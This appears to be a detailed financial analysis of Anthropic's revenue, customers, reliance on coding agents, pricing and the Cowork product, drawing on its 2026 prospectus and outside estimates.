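In July, Cape Fear Advisors listed the choice between gross and net revenue among the questions that only Anthropic's filing could answer. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported on the day the prospectus came out that Anthropic uses gross revenue. This weakens the argument in Dresser's memo that OpenAI's figures are closer to what a public company would have to report, because Anthropic has since become a public company while counting its cloud sales in full.

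In the spring, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes told Morningstar that neither company was reporting "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", meaning an audit by one of the four largest accounting firms. He was criticising their use of annualised revenue, which auditors have still not checked. However, Anthropic's audited accounts for 2025 use the gross method.

Anthropic's detailed case for calling itself the principal may appear in its correspondence with the SEC, whose staff question companies about their draft filings. The SEC later publishes these letters, and the questions can be specific. When SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, the staff asked whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic as a material contract, and the letter became public on 13 July. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before it releases the letters.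 If that wait is counted from Anthropic's listing in November, its letters are due in mid-December at the earliest.

If the staff did question the method, they did not stop Anthropic from using it. That is some reassurance, though not an endorsement.

### The February figure on a net basis

The same corrections can be applied to the $14 billion behind the February valuation. The memo's $8 billion deduction is about 27% of the $30 billion.

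| Figure | As Anthropic reported it | Net, if 6% to 10% lower | Net, on the memo's proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4.1–4.3 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Run rate, 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $12.6–13.2 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Run rate, 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | $27.0–28.2 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $29.9–31.2 billion | $24.4 billion |

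The best estimate for February is therefore around $13 billion. This assumes that the cloud companies' share of sales and their fees were about the same as in the summer, which nobody outside the companies can confirm. The memo's proportion gives $10.3 billion, a reasonable pessimistic estimate. Measured by net revenue, investors were paying somewhat more for each dollar of revenue than the announcement implied.

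The growth investors were betting on hardly depends on whether revenue is counted gross or net. If the cloud companies handle a steady share of sales and charge a steady percentage, both measures grow at the same rate. Gross revenue grows faster than net only when the cloud companies' share of sales or their fees rise, and the possible effect is limited. Even if their share of Anthropic's sales had gone from nothing to half during 2025, with a fee of 20%, net revenue would still have grown 10.7-fold that year, compared with 11.9-fold for gross revenue.

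## Enterprise customers and how their spending grew

In February, Anthropic offered evidence that it had gained many new customers and that existing ones were spending far more, but it gave only customer counts, not the revenue those customers brought in. The prospectus also gives the revenue, which suggests that most of the growth came from customers who were already using Claude.

### The share that comes from businesses

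"Enterprise customer" usually suggests a large organisation, but people who write about Anthropic's revenue tend to use the term for any business that pays for Claude. In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) put enterprise revenue at 80% of the total. Its analyst Rolfes gave Morningstar the same figure, and Patience also reported about 80%. None of them could check the figure against published accounts.

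Businesses must have supplied about 74% or more of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. According to Sacra, customers who each brought in at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion that year, or 74% of revenue, and very few individuals can spend that much on Claude. The figure is a minimum estimate because the accounts divide revenue by how customers pay rather than by who they are.

The other $9.2 billion came from about 40 million smaller customers, both individual subscribers and small businesses, who paid an average of $230 a year, slightly less than a year of Claude Pro. For the business share to reach 80%, the small businesses must have paid about $2.1 billion of that. inter.capital counts more than 300,000 business customers in total, so the smaller ones would have paid about $7,300 a year each, roughly the price of thirty basic seats. That is believable, so 80% is probably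 about right.

### The customer counts of February

Anthropic (2026) reported that the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in a year, but did not give the number itself. Run-rate revenue grew slightly more than tenfold over the same year, so the average large customer was probably spending more too, by about half if large customers' share of revenue held steady.

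Anthropic also said that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. At $1 million each, 500 customers would account for $500 million, less than 4% of the $14 billion run rate. The true figure was probably far higher, though nobody outside the company could tell by how much. Some of the 500 were existing customers whose spending had risen past $1 million, and even an increase from $900,000 to $1.1 million added one to the count.

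The claim that eight of the ten largest American companies used Claude was the weakest of the three because it did not show how much they spent. A company with hundreds of thousands of employees would count if one team of five had seats costing $100 a month. Anthropic did not name the eight companies.

All the counts of customers by spending level used run-rate revenue. If Anthropic applied its usual formula to each customer, a business counted as a million-dollar customer once it used about $77,000 of tokens in four weeks, even if it had spent almost nothing before.

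### The counts in the prospectus

The prospectus gives figures for the end of September 2026 and uses a stricter test. Rijo and Franzen (2026) note in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that it counts the revenue each customer generated over the previous twelve months.

| Customers spending at least | February 2026 (run rate) | September 2026 (past twelve months) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | up sevenfold in a year | over 11,900 |
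| $1 million | over 500 | over 1,900 |
| $10 million | not given | about 250 |

The number of million-dollar customers rose from 500 to 1,900 in under eight months, but this understates the growth because February's count was based on customers' annual pace of spending, while the prospectus counts what they had actually spent. A company that started using Claude in July and spent $150,000 a month would have reached an annual pace of $1.8 million by the end of September, enough to qualify under February's method. The prospectus would exclude it because it had spent only $450,000 in total. Many customers must have been in this position, since Anthropic's run rate in September was about twice its revenue for the past year. Patience had already reported more than 1,000 customers in this group by early April, when the run rate had also roughly doubled since February.

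In the new counts, about 10,000 customers spent between $100,000 and $1 million, so together they paid at most $10 billion of the $26.1 billion. The 1,900 customers who spent more than that must have paid at least $16 billion, or 46% of Anthropic's revenue for the year. The February count of million-dollar customers implied a minimum share of less than 4%.

### Net revenue retention

Net revenue retention measures what a fixed group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier. Here is an invented example:

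| Customer | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| C | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |

$1,800,000 ÷ $200,000 = 900%

Customer C has left, which lowers the total. The measure leaves out new business, so a fourth customer who joined six months ago would not count, however much it spent. Large increases from a few customers can also hide many departures.

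Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September. Its revenue in the year to September was about 12.9 times that of the year before. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same two periods, customers from the earlier year supplied about 70% (9/12.9) of the latest year's revenue, and newer customers supplied the rest.

Few people expected existing customers to increase their spending so much. In June, PitchBook estimated retention at 140%, which it called conservative, and set an upper limit of 170% until the filing gave better data. At 140%, new customers would have had to supply nearly 90% of revenue. As it turned out, the February investors were betting mainly on existing customers using Claude much more.

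*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the 900% to customers who started small. A company that tried Claude with $20,000 of tokens can easily spend $180,000 the next year, but growing from there to $1.6 million, and then to nearly $15 million, is much harder. Another ninefold increase across Anthropic's existing customers would bring their annual spending to about $320 billion, and one more would bring it to about $2.9 trillion.

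The slower growth in the third quarter already implies a lower figure. Retention excludes new customers, so it cannot exceed the growth of total revenue over the same period. Even if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be only 4.7 times as high after a year, so retention measured on quarterly revenue would be below 470%, though that could still be extraordinarily high.

### How one customer's spending widens

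Anthropic said in February that businesses typically started with a single use, such as the API, Claude Code or a business subscription, and then extended Claude across the organisation. Sacra's profile names some customers that have extended it widely.

The consulting and accounting firm PwC uses Claude internally and has begun building it into its client work. In one reported case, an underwriting process that had taken ten weeks now takes ten days. Each such project can bring Anthropic token sales from a company that was not seeking an AI supplier.

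Deloitte, another consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. At the basic list price of $20 a month, that many seats would cost $113 million a year. Deloitte could be paying much less, because large buyers often negotiate discounts and some employees may never use Claude, or much more if it also pays for tokens. An employee who gives an agent one $16 job a week adds about $69 a month to a $20 seat, which more than quadruples the company's bill for that person. Increases like this can give a business retention of several hundred per cent.

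The data company Snowflake has a partnership with Anthropic worth $200 million over several years. Under the deal, Snowflake offers Claude to its own customers and the two companies sell jointly. Even if the whole sum fell within two years, it would add only $100 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September.

Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

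### Outside evidence from Menlo and Ramp

Anthropic's own figures cannot show whether it was winning business from rivals or growing with the market, so investors mostly used two outside sources to find out.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, raised the estimate to 55%. It put OpenAI at 31%, up from 27%, and Google at 9%, down from 21%. These shares exclude subscriptions.

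Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and took part in the February round, so it gains if people believe that Anthropic is ahead. According to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which draws on payment data, about 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In Menlo's sample of 495, that 1% is about five people, so its estimate of where the money goes could also shift a good deal depending on which five answered.

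Menlo's total also looks high. Menlo estimates that the leading AI labs receive 69% of $177 billion in business spending on AI, or about $122 billion. Anthropic's run rate in September and OpenAI's from the summer add up to a little over $110 billion, including revenue from consumers.

The payment data come from Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense management software. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Payments are better evidence than survey answers, but the index can miss free tools and anything Ramp's customers buy without using Ramp. It probably also misses many sales of Claude through cloud providers, because the customer pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

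Ramp's customers also differ from typical businesses. In September, 55.9% of them paid for AI, while the US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey found that 19.8% of businesses used it in a two-week period ending in early May. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the Ramp result as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad.

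Anthropic overtook OpenAI on Ramp's measure in the spring. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI in May. In August, Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reported a shift back towards OpenAI. But by October, Anthropic had reached 44.8% and OpenAI 40.6%, according to Kharazian.

Begeek calls these percentages market shares, but a business can pay both companies, and many do. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in October, so the overlap must be at least:

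44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers on Ramp, and possibly more, were therefore also paying OpenAI. These customers can move work between the two without finding a new supplier.

Ramp's data support Menlo's ranking but give little indication of how large Anthropic's lead is in dollars. They also track Anthropic's total growth poorly. In October, businesses using Ramp increased their token spending on Anthropic by only 0.5%, while Anthropic's run rate rose about 14%. These figures can both be right if the growth came from foreign customers, subscriptions, cloud sales or large companies that don't use Ramp, but in that case Ramp's data miss most of that month's growth.

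### How lasting the revenue is

Anthropic relies less on its largest customers than it did in 2025. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue that year, or about $550 million. No customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together supplied about 25%, or $8.3 billion.

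That share seems to be falling. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. If they were the same five all year, their share in the first half must have been about 29%. They still paid an average of more than $700 million each in the third quarter. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic roughly 4% of its revenue but would not undo its growth since February. Anthropic still expects a limited number of customers to supply a significant part of its revenue, and warns that some customers' shares may rise.

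Contracts guarantee little of Anthropic's future revenue. At the end of September, customers had committed to spend $13.8 billion, which is less than two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's pace, and some of it may not be due for years. Commitments grew 28% from June, more slowly than quarterly revenue, so they covered fewer months of sales than before.

Customers also change models quickly. Lorica reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. They could presumably switch to a rival's model just as quickly.

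Anthropic may also have to turn away some revenue. It attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue to customers who broke its rules, which comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A large distillation effort could easily cost more than $1 million, so some of these customers may be among the 1,900. Removing the full 7% would still leave third-quarter revenue of $15.8 billion, more than eleven times the figure a year earlier.

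### The complaints about AI bills

A more serious threat is that honest customers decide Claude costs too much. Around the time Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described companies alarmed by their AI bills. An early investor in Anthropic said companies were beginning to realize how much they spent on Claude. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said concern over costs was the fairest criticism of AI so far.

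The consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. This is limited evidence against Claude, because the survey covered AI of every kind and a company that uses Claude to build more software may gain a great deal without cutting costs. In McKinsey's survey in May and June, which asked about profit instead, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase, according to Benaich, so most companies were still paying for AI without yet seeing a benefit in their results.

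Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, which suggests that the complaints did not lead to widespread cuts. Growth did slow, perhaps partly because customers became more careful. Falling prices could ease the pressure on them. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in a month, while spending on AI rose slightly. Customers were getting much more for about the same money, which does little for Anthropic's revenue.

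The main reply to the complaints is that Claude is still a tiny expense for most large companies. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses in the third quarter. For a company with costs of $20 billion a year, that share would be under $20 million. Doubling its spending on Claude would raise its total costs by less than 0.1%.

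However, the companies with the most room to spend more probably don't supply most of the revenue. The Fortune 500 takes in roughly $20 trillion a year, or $5 trillion a quarter. Even if the half that are large customers took in all of that, 0.1% of it would be about $5 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Much of the rest comes from businesses that already spend heavily. Among the 1% of Ramp's businesses that spend the most on AI, the median is $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median business overall. Kharazian describes the heavy spenders as mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, and finds that high spending has not spread much beyond those fields. These companies have the strongest reason to look for a cheaper model, and because they are similar, many could cut back at the same time.

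## Dependence on coding

Many of Claude's biggest customers probably use it to write software. Claude Code alone supplied about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February, and makers of other coding tools were also buying Claude. The $380 billion valuation therefore depended partly on whether programmers would keep paying and whether other office workers would come to use agents as heavily as programmers do.

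### Why a coding agent earns more than a chat

A chat may need only one request to the model, but a coding agent sends one for each step of a job. Every request contains the whole conversation so far.

Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes five requests used to fix one failing test. The table lists those steps with invented token counts.

| Request | New text read | Earlier text read again | Text written |
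|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the task, ask for the test file | 20,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 2. Read the test, ask for the code it tests | 4,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 3. Read the code, write a correction | 6,000 | 24,000 | 500 |
| 4. Confirm the correction, run the test | 1,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 5. Read the result, write a summary | 2,000 | 31,000 | 200 |
| Total | 33,000 | 105,000 | 1,300 |

When Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Text that the model has just processed is cheaper because Anthropic stores the result in a cache. Reading it again cost $0.50 per million tokens, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports, and LangDB's *claude-opus-4.6 by anthropic* gives $6.25 per million for reading new text and storing it. The repair therefore cost:

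33,000 new tokens × $6.25 per million = $0.21

105,000 repeated tokens × $0.50 per million = $0.05

1,300 written tokens × $25 per million = $0.03

Total: $0.29

A chat with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer would cost 1.5 cents, so even this small repair earns Anthropic about 20 times as much. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* (Willison, 2026) lists that cheaper model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which would bring the repair to about 17 cents.

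Longer jobs cost disproportionately more because the model rereads the whole conversation with each request. If each of *n* requests adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 210*k* tokens for twenty requests and 820*k* for forty, so doubling the length of a session almost quadruples the reading. Over forty requests, 95% of the tokens read are repeats.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative code repair that reads 1.25 million tokens and writes 18,500. If 95% of the input tokens are repeated and read from the cache, the repair costs $1.45 at Opus 4.6 prices, compared with $6.71 without caching. It uses about 1,270 times as many tokens as the short chat but, with caching, costs only 96 times as much.

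When Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 real software problems, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as people's conversations with a model about code. Willison quotes a far lower estimate from Anthropic, in which agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and teams of agents about 15 times as many. Anthropic's figures are averages from its own data, while Bai and colleagues measured only long repairs. The multiple depends heavily on the task, but agents use more tokens than chats by both estimates.

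Programmers' bills are a better guide to revenue. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, or $50 to $60 a month. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's figures had risen to $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month. The monthly figure rose faster than the daily one, which suggests that developers were also using Claude Code on more days.

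These averages apply to customers who pay by the token. A subscriber pays nothing extra to run another job, so Anthropic bears the cost until the subscriber reaches a usage limit and buys more usage.

### From general release to $2.5 billion

Anthropic released a test version of Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Anthropic says Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue six months later, in November. On 12 February 2026, it announced that the figure was $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of January. Run-rate revenue was therefore probably around $1.25 billion in early January, and most of the growth since November came in the six weeks before the announcement.

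Anthropic's total run rate rose by about $5 billion in those weeks, from $9 billion to $14 billion. Claude Code supplied about a quarter of that increase, and its share of the total rose from about 14% to 18%:

$2.5 billion ÷ $14 billion = 17.9%

Business subscriptions to Claude Code quadrupled over the same period, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*. Subscriptions grew faster than revenue, so many of the new ones may have been small. At $200 a month each, about a million developers would generate $2.5 billion a year.

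The 18% figure partly depends on how Anthropic divides up subscription revenue. A business seat has a single usage allowance for chat, Claude Code and Cowork, so Anthropic has to decide how much of the fee to count as Claude Code revenue. The February announcement did not explain how it does this.

### Coding tools from other companies

Claude Code's share also leaves out what Anthropic earns from other coding tools. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, let programmers choose Claude, and the toolmaker then pays Anthropic for the tokens. Anthropic counts those payments as API revenue, although the tokens are used to write software, as in Claude Code.

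Estimates of this second source are poor. Amplifying repeats a Cursor employee's undated estimate that Cursor made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's business. That cannot be right for 2025 as a whole, when the two largest customers each supplied 12% of revenue. The estimate might describe an earlier period, when Anthropic was much smaller, or only one part of its sales.

Cursor's revenue suggests a lower figure. Its run rate in February 2026 was about $2 billion, compared with roughly $2.5 billion for Claude Code. If Cursor spent half its revenue on Claude, it added about $1 billion to Anthropic's run rate. Together with Claude Code, that would bring coding to about $3.5 billion, or 25% of the total, before counting GitHub Copilot.

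If Cursor and GitHub were the two largest customers, and each still supplied 12% of revenue in February, they would have been paying a combined $3.4 billion a year, and coding would have supplied 42% of the run rate. That estimate is probably too high, because Cursor's half of the payments would have been $1.7 billion, nearly all of its revenue. Neither estimate includes companies that had built their own coding tools on the API, or people who asked for code in an ordinary chat. Coding probably supplied between a quarter and two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, well above the 18% from Claude Code alone.

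### The 4% of public code changes

The 4% estimate that Anthropic cited in February came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), published on 5 February, gave it as a share of public commits (saved sets of changes to a program's code) on GitHub. According to Amplifying, the share was double the previous month's.

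O'Laughlin and colleagues cite GitHub's data and their own team as sources. They most likely counted the line that Claude Code adds to each commit naming Claude as co-author, which anyone can search for in public commits. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* used the same line to collect 7.8 million commits from about 186,000 people over 13 months. However, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) warns that simple counts from GitHub's website are imprecise and may include false matches.

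A bigger problem is that companies keep most of their code private, so the businesses that supply over half of Claude Code's revenue could double their use without changing the 4%. The count also leaves out commits whose label programmers have removed, and work Claude does in tools that don't add one. But a labelled commit may be mostly a person's work, and a one-word correction counts as much as a new program.

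*Agentic Much?* (2026) measured adoption differently, by looking for traces of any coding agent in 128,018 GitHub projects. It estimated that 22% of them had used one by 21 February, up from the 15% to 19% that *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* gives for October. Many projects had therefore tried an agent, but most commits were still made without one, which left plenty of room for growth. The 4% figure is reasonable evidence that Claude Code was spreading quickly in public projects, but it is weak evidence about revenue because neither study measured spending.

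O'Laughlin and colleagues also forecast that Claude Code would account for more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. That forecast could be met even if growth slowed, since the share would have passed 20% in April if it had kept doubling every month.

### Why reliance on coding could be a weakness

Programmers can change models more easily than most businesses can change suppliers. Cursor and similar tools offer models from several companies in one menu, and a program keeps working whichever model wrote it. OpenAI sells Codex, a direct competitor to Claude Code. Programmers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One business customer told Axios that some of these "are as good without the price tag".

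Bai and colleagues provide some evidence that Claude was expensive for the work it did. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5, which was also highly accurate. GPT-5 also cost less per token, at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, compared with $3 and $15 for Sonnet.

Coding agents also waste some of the tokens that customers buy. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest, with little or no improvement in accuracy. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. Anthropic earns money from this repetition, but a rival whose agents avoid it can win customers.

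The same experiment gives less reason to fear competition from cheap open-weight models. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used more tokens than any of the other seven models and solved the fewest problems.

Anthropic's position is also awkward because it competes with its own customers. Developers were leaving Cursor for Claude Code, according to Amplifying. Each developer who switches may bring Anthropic more money, but the losses give Cursor more reason to buy models from other companies or build its own. Cursor had already released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025.

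Smaller toolmakers also complained. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering the use of tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, under Claude subscriptions. OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then shutting out the open-source alternatives, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms*.

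### Coding as the first of many uses

O'Laughlin and colleagues answered this worry a week before the funding announcement. They called coding a "beachhead" and argued that most office work follows the same pattern, in which someone reads scattered information, thinks about it, writes something and checks the result. More than a billion people do such work. Claude Code had shown that an agent could do all of these steps for software, and Cowork was already applying the same technology to other jobs.

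Their case also rests on cost. An American office worker costs an employer about $350 to $500 a day, and they estimate that an agent costs $6 to $7 a day and returns 10 to 30 times that. To reach the lower return, the agent must save about $65 a day, or roughly a sixth of the person's work. At the $13 a day that Anthropic later reported for programmers, it would have to save twice as much for the same return. That is still believable for a programmer, but harder to show for a lawyer or a sales manager.

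An agent's work is harder to check in other office jobs than in coding. Software often comes with tests that an agent can run in seconds, so it can find its own mistakes and try again without a person. A contract or a market forecast has no such test. If an employee has to read everything the agent produces, the customer saves less, and the agent also stops sooner and uses fewer tokens. Other office work could therefore attract many customers but bring in less revenue from each than coding does.

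The market for coding agents still had room to grow, however. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of respondents used AI but only 31% used coding agents. Anthropic could grow for some time by selling agents to programmers who didn't yet use them, even if no other profession adopted them.

### Rivals, price cuts and revenue after February

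Anthropic's customers soon had good reasons to leave. In April, Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reported that Anthropic had admitted causing a drop in Claude Code's quality that had angered users for weeks. That same week, some people found that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic called this a limited test and that neither demand nor revenue had slowed.

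Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion in early April to $47 billion in May, so any customer departures were too few to stop its growth. This is good evidence that customers didn't suddenly leave in large numbers, but it doesn't prove they are loyal. O'Laughlin and colleagues had expected a shortage of computing power to hold back Anthropic's growth, and a company with more demand than it can serve can lose customers for a while without losing revenue.

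Coding benchmarks were a poor guide to whether Anthropic's lead would last. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) rated the company's competitive position highly, partly because Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Mowshowitz links the slower third quarter to unpopular models, including Opus 4.8.

Competition also limited what Anthropic could charge. In June it dropped a plan to count automated use and outside tools separately from subscription limits. Subscribers would have received a monthly credit for such use, $20 on the Pro plan, and paid API rates once they had spent it. The Decoder wrote that a possible price war with OpenAI and the coming share sale had probably prompted the reversal.

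Token prices fell too. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6. Anthropic estimates in *Claude Opus 4.8* that typical work costs 40% less on it than on Opus 5. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5, which stayed at $2 and $10.

These reductions are smaller than they look. AllMind quotes Anthropic's statement that models from Claude 4.7 onwards divide the same text into about 30% more tokens. For a fixed amount of text, the price of Opus relative to February is therefore:

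0.80 × 1.30 = 1.04

Reading the same file costs about 4% more on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 4.6, although the newer model may finish a job in fewer steps.

The price cut most clearly aimed at agents came on 1 September, when Anthropic lowered the price of rereading stored text on its Fable model from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, as Forkast reported. The other prices stayed at $10 and $50. If storing new text costs $12.50 per million tokens, in line with the usual 25% surcharge, the cost of the 1.25-million-token repair falls 31%, from $2.89 to $2.00. A short chat costs the same as before because it involves almost no rereading.

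Nolan quotes an estimate that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by $600 million. Over a year, that would be $2.4 billion, nearly Claude Code's entire run rate in February. But lower prices cancelled only about a tenth of the increase in revenue that Anthropic would otherwise have had. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's products, not just coding. It also includes only one month of the September price cut, whose full effect will appear in the fourth quarter.

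Toolmakers have become less important to Anthropic in relative terms, since no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But 10% of that revenue is $3.3 billion, six times what each of the two largest customers paid in all of 2025. Cursor could have bought far more Claude than before and still fallen below 10%, so the revenue shares do not show whether Cursor's own model replaced much of its Claude use.

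The accounts also don't show how much Anthropic still depends on coding, because they don't divide revenue by product. The February figure of $2.5 billion for Claude Code is still the one cited, and Amplifying gives it alongside company-wide figures from May. If Claude Code had kept its 18% share, it would have supplied about $14.5 billion of October's $81 billion run rate. That would take about six million developers paying $200 a month each, which is plausible for a tool sold worldwide. Coding could therefore have grown as fast as the rest of the company, so the rise in total revenue doesn't by itself show that demand has spread to other work.

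## Cowork, Opus 4.6 and the enterprise plugins

Cowork was Anthropic's main attempt to sell agents to office workers who don't write code. Anthropic launched it in January 2026, during the fundraising, and then released plugins for jobs such as law and finance and a new model, Opus 4.6. Investors had settled on the $380 billion valuation before any of these came out, although Anthropic cited them all in the funding announcement.

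### The order of the launches

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Bloomberg reports funding talks at $350 billion before the new money |
| 12 January | Cowork, for Max subscribers with Apple computers |
| 16 January | Cowork for Pro subscribers |
| 23 January | Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans |
| 30 January | Eleven open-source plugins |
| 3 February | Software and data companies' shares fall sharply |
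| 5 February | Opus 4.6 |
| 10 February | Cowork for Windows |
| 12 February | Anthropic announces the $30 billion round |
| 24 February | Ten more plugins and private plugin collections |

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a log of changes to the Claude apps, confirm the launches on 12 and 16 January and on 5 and 24 February. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), has updates dated 23 January and 10 February. The log does not include the eleven plugins, but SiliconANGLE (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported them on 30 January.

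Anthropic claimed more than thirty new products and features in January, but the log lists only six changes for that month, including the removal of two old models. The log doesn't cover everything Anthropic sells, and the plugins could make up about a third of the thirty if Anthropic counted each one separately.

### How Cowork works

According to Anthropic, programmers who had bought Claude Code for coding soon used it for almost everything else. Cowork gives other people the same agent in a simpler form. The user chooses a folder in which Claude can read, edit and create files, and Claude can't open other files without the user's permission. In the first version, the agent ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

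Suppose an employee has a folder of forty receipt screenshots and asks Claude for a list of expenses. Claude first makes a plan, such as reading the date and amount from each screenshot, entering them in a table and adding up the amounts. It reports its progress as it works, and the employee can queue other tasks in the meantime. It asks for permission before taking a significant action, such as deleting duplicate screenshots. It saves the finished spreadsheet in the same folder. In an ordinary chat, the employee would have had to upload the screenshots and perhaps copy the answer into a spreadsheet.

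Cowork can also use connectors, which link Claude to outside information and software, and a browser extension for tasks on websites.

When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned that Claude might misinterpret an instruction and delete files the user wanted to keep. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. These are serious risks for a law firm or a bank with confidential files. Anthropic called Cowork a "research preview" until 9 April, when it made the product generally available and let companies on its Enterprise plan switch it on for only some teams. Many large companies therefore had good reason to limit themselves to trials in February.

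### What a plugin contains

Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists four kinds of component a plugin can contain. The table illustrates them with an invented plugin for a company's legal department.

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions for a recurring job | The terms the company accepts in a confidentiality agreement |
| Connector | A link to other software | Access to the company's store of signed contracts |
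| Slash command | A typed shortcut that starts a job | A command to review a new agreement |
| Sub-agent | A version of Claude set up for one part of the job | A checker that only compares clauses with the company's rules |

Anthropic's real legal plugin reviews contracts, sorts confidentiality agreements by how much attention they need and checks compliance, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026). With the invented plugin, a lawyer who receives a confidentiality agreement from a supplier saves it in the folder and types the command. Claude reads the company's rules, which allow such agreements to last three years, and fetches the last contract with the same supplier. The sub-agent compares the clauses and finds that the new agreement lasts five years. Claude drafts a replacement clause and saves a short memo recommending that the company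 negotiate. The lawyer still has to check the memo, because a missed clause could cost far more than the time saved is worth.

The other ten plugins covered finance, sales, marketing, data analysis, customer support, product management, biology research, company document search, personal productivity and plugin creation. Anthropic had built all eleven for its own staff. Scott White, its head of product for enterprise, told Axios that customers could now delegate "entire projects" specific to their company and role.

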